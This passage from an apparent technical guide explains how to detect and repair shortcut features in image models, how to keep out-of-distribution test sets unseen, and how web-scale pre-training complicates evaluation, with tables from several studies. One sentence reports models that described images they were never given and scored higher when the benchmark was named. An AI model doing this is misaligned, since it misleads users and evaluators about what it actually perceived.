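A network may use several irrelevant features, or shortcuts, at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues found that repairs for one shortcut could increase the harm from another. In UrbanCars, one of their datasets, the two shortcuts are the background and an object that appears with the car.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a linear classifier. The features are independent given the label, so each adds its own evidence, as in the log-odds formula. Suppose that in training a car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 80%. They then contribute evidence of ln 9, ln 19 and ln 4, or about 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. For cars whose shape points to the correct label, a positive total in the table means the classifier answers correctly.

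| Features that contradict the label | Before repair | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Background | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Object | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Before the repair, the classifier is right about cars on a misleading background because shape and object together outweigh the background. Once the repair removes the object's influence, shape alone is too weak, and the classifier gets these cars wrong. A test of the background would now show a serious failure, even though the classifier gives the background no more weight than before.

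Cars with two misleading features are still misclassified, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups. Removing the background first would have corrected the errors in every group. In general, the developer can remove shortcuts one at a time, strongest first, until the relevant feature outweighs all the others combined.

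In simulations, the theory predicted the direction of the change in accuracy in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. The simulated data met the theory's assumptions, so this confirms the mathematics more than its relevance to practice. Alavi also reports the predicted pattern in deep networks on synthetic and real images. But a deep network can respond in ways the linear model leaves out, such as learning a new shortcut after losing an old one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns of this and notes that the usual evaluations only check whether a model avoids shortcuts researchers already know about.

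#### Edits that change the label

Alavi's model also gives a limit on bad edits. Suppose the developer removes a shortcut by training on edited images, and a fraction δ of the edits accidentally reverse the relevant feature while the label stays the same. If the relevant feature agrees with the label with probability p, every group in the table stays correct only while

δ < (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

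where R is the total evidence from the remaining shortcuts and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)). With the background removed and the object still present, R is ln 4 and σ(R) is 0.8, so the limit is (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.8, or 12.5%. Removing the object as well raises it to 50%.

The limit can be far lower if the training data are otherwise perfectly clean and the classifier fits every example. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 training points reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps. A penalty on large weights made the classifier more tolerant of bad edits. A developer who uses an image editor should therefore have people check a sample of the edits and stop training before the network fits every one of them.

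#### Which tests to repeat

After a repair, the developer needs to rerun all the earlier tests, including those that the original network passed. In the car example, the classifier would have passed the background test before the repair, because it correctly identified cars when only the background was misleading. Shifting both features together would have revealed the problem from the start.

The developer should also measure held-out accuracy after the repair to see how much accuracy the model has lost on familiar inputs. Because behaviour under shift varies with the random seed, the developer should repair several copies of the model using different seeds and compare the spread of their results with the gain from the repair.

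### Keeping a test set unseen

Repeated testing gradually makes an OOD test set act like training data, even if the network never trains on its images. Each time a developer keeps the repair with the best score, that choice carries information about the test images into the model.

Suppose a developer makes 50 repaired networks that all have a true accuracy of 80% on blond men, and tests them on 100 photographs. Each score has a standard error of four points, so if the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 89% on average. On new photographs, that network would average 80%. With 1,000 photographs, the best score would be about 83%. In practice, similar networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the best score is less inflated. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had inflated scores on the ImageNet test set, but that set is far larger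 than most minority groups.

Developers learn more about a test set by looking at the network's errors on it than by using its scores to choose a model. A developer who sees that the network fails on blond men with beards may collect more photographs of them to train on. That is a sensible repair, but the score on the same test set will then overstate how well the network handles failures that nobody has looked at.

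Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this leakage in their oracle experiments by allowing each method 20 queries to the test domain, one for each combination of settings. They also fixed the length of training in advance, since checking accuracy after every epoch would have added many more queries. They mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy as another option, which makes it harder to fit a model to the details of the test set.

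A developer can apply the same principle by dividing the shifted data into three parts before starting any repair:

- A development set for finding bugs and examining errors, with no limit on use.
- A selection set for comparing repaired models by their group accuracies, without looking at individual images.
- A final set for testing the one chosen model.

No person's data should appear in more than one part. The final set should also contain some shifts that the other two lack, such as red hair or another hospital. If a network trained on extra grey-haired faces does well on grey hair but badly on red, the repair has worked for grey hair but has not made the network less sensitive to hair colour in general.

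If the chosen model fails the final test and the developer uses that result to design another repair, the final set becomes development data, and the next model must be tested on a new set. Collecting more than one final set at the start is therefore worthwhile. With 400 images per group, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

Rare groups may not have enough images for all three parts. With only 30 photographs, a developer might reserve most of them for the final test and use edited or generated images for training and selection. Even a test on all 30 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could detect a repair that failed badly but couldn't show which of two good repairs was better.

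## Testing models pre-trained on web-scale data

The tests described so far assume a known training set, in which a developer can count the blond men and hold out some photographs. Many current models are instead pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images and texts from the web, and the companies that build them often don't disclose these data. A developer then can't tell whether a test photograph is OOD or was already in the training data. Public OOD test sets are also on the web, so the training data may include them.

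### Two training sets and two kinds of shift

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Test images can then differ from the fine-tuning data, the pre-training data, or both. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on photographs of cats and dogs and tests it on cartoons. The fine-tuning data contains no cartoons, but they are common on the web. If the model scores well, it can recognise cartoon animals, which may be all the developer needs, but it may still fail on a style missing from both datasets.

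Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this effect in a ResNet-50 pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They either retrained only its last layer, which leaves the pre-trained features unchanged, or fine-tuned the whole network. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles.

| Test images | Last layer only | Whole network |
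|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |

On photographs, the network gained nothing from learning new features, so the pre-trained ones probably account for most of its accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network helped a great deal on sketches, which resemble ImageNet least. The researchers attribute the result on photographs to test information leaking through pre-training. They recommend comparing algorithms on networks trained from scratch or pre-trained without labels.

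The evidence for a leak is indirect, because fine-tuning a whole network can damage useful features, which would also favour retraining only the last layer. The comparison shows how much a score depends on pre-training, but not whether the pre-training data contained images similar to the test images.

When the pre-training data are public, researchers can search them for images like those in a test set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this for ImageNet-C, a standard test set of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions added. They easily found similar corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. A model trained on that collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar corruptions.

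The researchers designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. The new images were about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also less accurate on them, but that alone doesn't show the images were unfamiliar, since a heavy distortion might have destroyed the object. To check, they fine-tuned one model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the images still contained enough information to identify the object.

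The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. That is good evidence that web-scale models can handle some unfamiliar inputs. It provides little evidence about whether they rely on spurious correlations, because every class received the same distortions and none of them predicted the label. The test set is also now public, so future models may train on it.

### Splitting test images by what the model already knows

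An image can be in the pre-training data without the model having learned much from it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues therefore measured learning directly in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025). Before any fine-tuning, they calculated an alignment score for each test image from a CLIP model's embeddings of the image and its class name:

alignment = (f(image) · f(text)) / (‖f(image)‖ ‖f(text)‖).

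Here f gives the embedding, and the text names the correct class, as in "a photo of a dog". A higher score means the model already associates the image with its class.

They scored the images in five DomainBed datasets. Many images scoring below 0.15 had the wrong label, and those above 0.40 often contained the class name as written text, so they discarded both groups. They split the remaining images at a score of 0.21, where accuracy began to rise noticeably. They then fine-tuned the model with various methods and tested it on each part. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets.

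| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Upper bound, also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP. Both methods were more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on well-aligned and poorly aligned images, but they were still much less accurate on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on pre-trained features and learn few new ones that generalise.

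The averages somewhat overstate CLIPood's failure to generalize to poorly aligned images. The upper bound also falls by 15 points, so these images are harder even for a model trained on the test domain. Much of the remaining gap comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on poorly aligned images and the upper bound was 83.2%. Without that dataset, CLIPood is 7.6 points below the upper bound on poorly aligned images and 0.4 points below it on well-aligned ones, compared with 18.7 and 6.3 points in the full averages.

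The researchers call the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". These names are easy to misread, because a low alignment score can simply mean that the object is small and the scene contains many other things. They also measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, which predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than alignment did. A developer with access to a CLIP-like model can use the alignment score to find images the model has learned poorly, but not to find out what it was trained on.

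### Why a positive correlation doesn't show robustness

OODSelect searches for images on which models with better held-out accuracy do worse. For models trained on the benchmarks, it found large subsets of this kind in some datasets, such as the chest X-rays, but only a small one in PACS. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried vision-language models on the selected images. These models worked zero-shot, meaning that nobody had trained them specifically for the task. The reversal disappeared. The weakest correlations between accuracy on the benchmark's training distribution and accuracy on the selected images were all positive:

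| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this comparison does not show that vision-language models avoid spurious correlations. The models were not explicitly trained on either set of images, so both sets may be out of distribution for them. Or the models may have trained on these public datasets, in which case both sets are in distribution. In either case, the comparison no longer measures how performance changes between familiar and unfamiliar data.

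A third reason for caution is the way OODSelect chooses images. Suppose animals in a wildlife dataset's training images usually appear in daylight. Models trained on those images can gain held-out accuracy by relying on daylight and then fail on infrared pictures, which OODSelect will pick out. A zero-shot model could not have learned this association from the same images. It may have learned other shortcuts from the web, but OODSelect did not choose the images to contradict those. Some zero-shot models may be better than others on every kind of image, which would produce a positive correlation.

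### Collecting spurious correlations from real errors

Without the training data, a developer can't count which features go with which labels. Yang, Lee and colleagues started from a model's mistakes instead. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), they describe how they built a benchmark of 124 spurious correlations:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
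2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious feature could explain, which left 1,717. Human reviewers kept 194 and corrected the suggested features where necessary.
3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. An image generator made ten images from each description.
4. They kept a question if accuracy was at least 30 points lower with the feature present for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

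A model may answer that it is raining when an image shows a person holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. If the umbrella causes the error, the model should do better on sunny scenes without one.

The last step uses only ten images per group, so a feature can pass by chance. If a feature has no effect and a model is right on 80% of images with or without it, the model's measured accuracy will still be at least 30 points lower with the feature about 8% of the time. With three such models whose errors are independent, at least one will show this drop about 22% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance can't explain most of the 124 correlations, but it may explain some.

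The researchers tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated images with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Original misleading questions | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
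| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model beat guessing on the original questions. The best score was 37.9%, although the paper's abstract gives 37.1%. The scores are low partly because GPT-4o had already answered every question wrongly, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. This selection affects the scores on generated images less, but the ordinary questions may differ from those images in other ways. The matching images without the feature would make a cleaner comparison, but the researchers used them only to filter the questions.

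Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two percentage points.

#### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives averages over five random splits.

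| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

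Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features and attending to the whole scene. They say the models became less accurate on ordinary questions because much of their usual accuracy had come from shortcuts.

A simpler explanation fits the same results. In the generated training images, the answer usually associated with the feature is always wrong. A model could learn to reject that answer, which would work on unseen correlations but fail on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. To separate the two explanations, the fine-tuning data should also include scenes where the feature and the correct answer agree, such as people with umbrellas in the rain. A model that examines the whole scene should do well on both kinds of scene.

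### One OOD test set is not enough

Even a sound OOD test covers only one kind of shift. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied whether success on one OOD set correlates with success on another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. They trained each model on either SNLI or MNLI and tested it on seven other datasets.

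The table shows results for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI. SciTail comes from science questions, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | SNLI (held-out) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo 2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so a developer who tested on only one of these datasets would choose a model based on which dataset they happened to use.

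Accuracy on two OOD sets can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers recorded accuracy at many points during fine-tuning and calculated partial correlations:

1. For each OOD set d, fit a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from held-out accuracy.
2. At each point t, subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy: e(d, t) = OOD accuracy − f(held-out accuracy).
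3. Correlate these differences between two OOD sets.

Suppose that a held-out accuracy of 90% usually goes with 70% on SciTail and 55% on PAWS. If the model instead scores 74% and 52% at some point, it is 4 points above the usual score on SciTail and 3 points below it on PAWS. When the differences are often in opposite directions like this, the partial correlation is negative, which means that a model that does unexpectedly well on one set tends to do unexpectedly badly on the other.

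The partial correlations between test sets followed no clear trend. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models.

These correlations describe fluctuations during training on at most 128 examples, for only one task. A better finished model may still do better on most OOD sets, as larger OPT models often did. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the pre-training data included the test sets, because most of their checks were inconclusive. But their results don't support treating one OOD score as a measure of a general ability to generalise.

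A developer should therefore choose several OOD sets that change different features, and report each score separately. Using several sets also limits the harm from tuning a model to its test set. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on a single NICO++ test domain, the average score was 1.26 points higher than when they used validation data from the training domains. When they had to use the same settings for three test domains, the advantage fell to 0.72 points.

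### Results from 2026

SpuriVerse's models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer systems. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, tested 24 models, including several released in 2026, on 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small change to the second image changes the correct answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model gets both answers right. The collapse rate measures how often it fails to update:

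collapse rate = pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer twice / pairs with at least one correct answer.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

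The newer models respond to changes in the relevant evidence far more reliably than GPT-4o, though even the best fail on about a fifth of the pairs. A model can also have a low collapse rate because its answers are unstable. When the researchers edited an irrelevant part of the image, Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer in 2% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 40%.

How the model is asked also matters. The main test used a separate conversation for each image. When Qwen3.6-Plus received both images in one conversation, it repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the pairs counted, although that rate has a slightly different denominator.

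Other tests more directly contradict the patterns a model has learned. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on images edited to violate the usual pattern. In 84.5% of the edited cases, it gave the answer that fit the usual pattern. On industrial images, however, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 85.1%. GPT-5 is also an older model, and its successors may not have the same weakness to the same degree.

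These studies show progress, but some failures remained in mid-2026. They don't establish how the newest models would score on SpuriVerse. *VisualFLIP* changes the relevant feature and checks whether the answer changes, while a test for what Hu and colleagues call a bug changes an irrelevant feature and checks whether the answer stays the same.

### Testing a feature when only the outputs are available

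Many developers can send a model inputs and read its answers but can't inspect or retrain it. They can still use most of the feature-by-feature procedure, because it requires only labelled inputs and the model's answers.

A developer can still list candidate features by hand or ask another model for suggestions. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model small batches of unlabelled texts and asked it for recurring surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. The model also wrote a short true-or-false test in code for each pattern, so a program could sort the texts the same way every time.

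The developer can then compare the model's performance across groups of images. To test whether umbrellas affect a model's weather predictions, for example, the developer needs photographs of sun and rain, with and without umbrellas. If the model does worse on sunny scenes with an umbrella and rainy scenes without one than on the other two groups, it probably relies on umbrellas to predict rain. The developer can run this test without knowing what was in the training data.

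Edited images allow a more direct test, but they need careful checking. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers generated 936 images that contradict familiar patterns and rejected 426 of them. They accepted 88.9% of the images for colour questions but only 36.4% of those for counting. *EviSafe* (2026) warns that edits to whole scenes are less reliable than edits to objects, text or their immediate surroundings. Real photographs may therefore be better for testing backgrounds.

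The developer can measure the effect of editing itself by having the editor reproduce an image without changing its content, a control used in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). Suppose adding an umbrella makes 30 of 200 correct answers wrong, while reproducing the images makes 6 wrong. The umbrella then accounts for about 12 percentage points of lost accuracy, with a standard error of roughly 3 points.

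The same questions are also worth asking with no image attached. A question that a model can answer without its image is a poor test of whether the model uses the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) documents models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, that described images nobody had given them. Their accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark. The developer can reduce the risk that a model has already trained on the test by taking new photographs and keeping them private.

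Some steps are no longer possible or become less certain:

- The developer can't measure true held-out accuracy, because nobody outside the company knows what the training distribution was. Accuracy on ordinary inputs from the intended use can serve as the baseline instead.
- The pattern of errors can suggest marginal or conditional reliance but can't confirm it, since the definitions depend on how often the feature went with each label in training.
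- Methods that need the network's internal activations or gradients are unavailable. The developer can still search for slices with the embeddings of another model, such as CLIP.
- Retraining on balanced data is impossible as a control unless the provider offers fine-tuning, and even then the pre-training data stay the same.

If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the developer can ask each question several times and record how often each answer appears. This can reveal an influence too weak to change the most common answer. The developer should also record the exact model version and repeat the tests when the provider replaces it, because a result for one version may not apply to the next.
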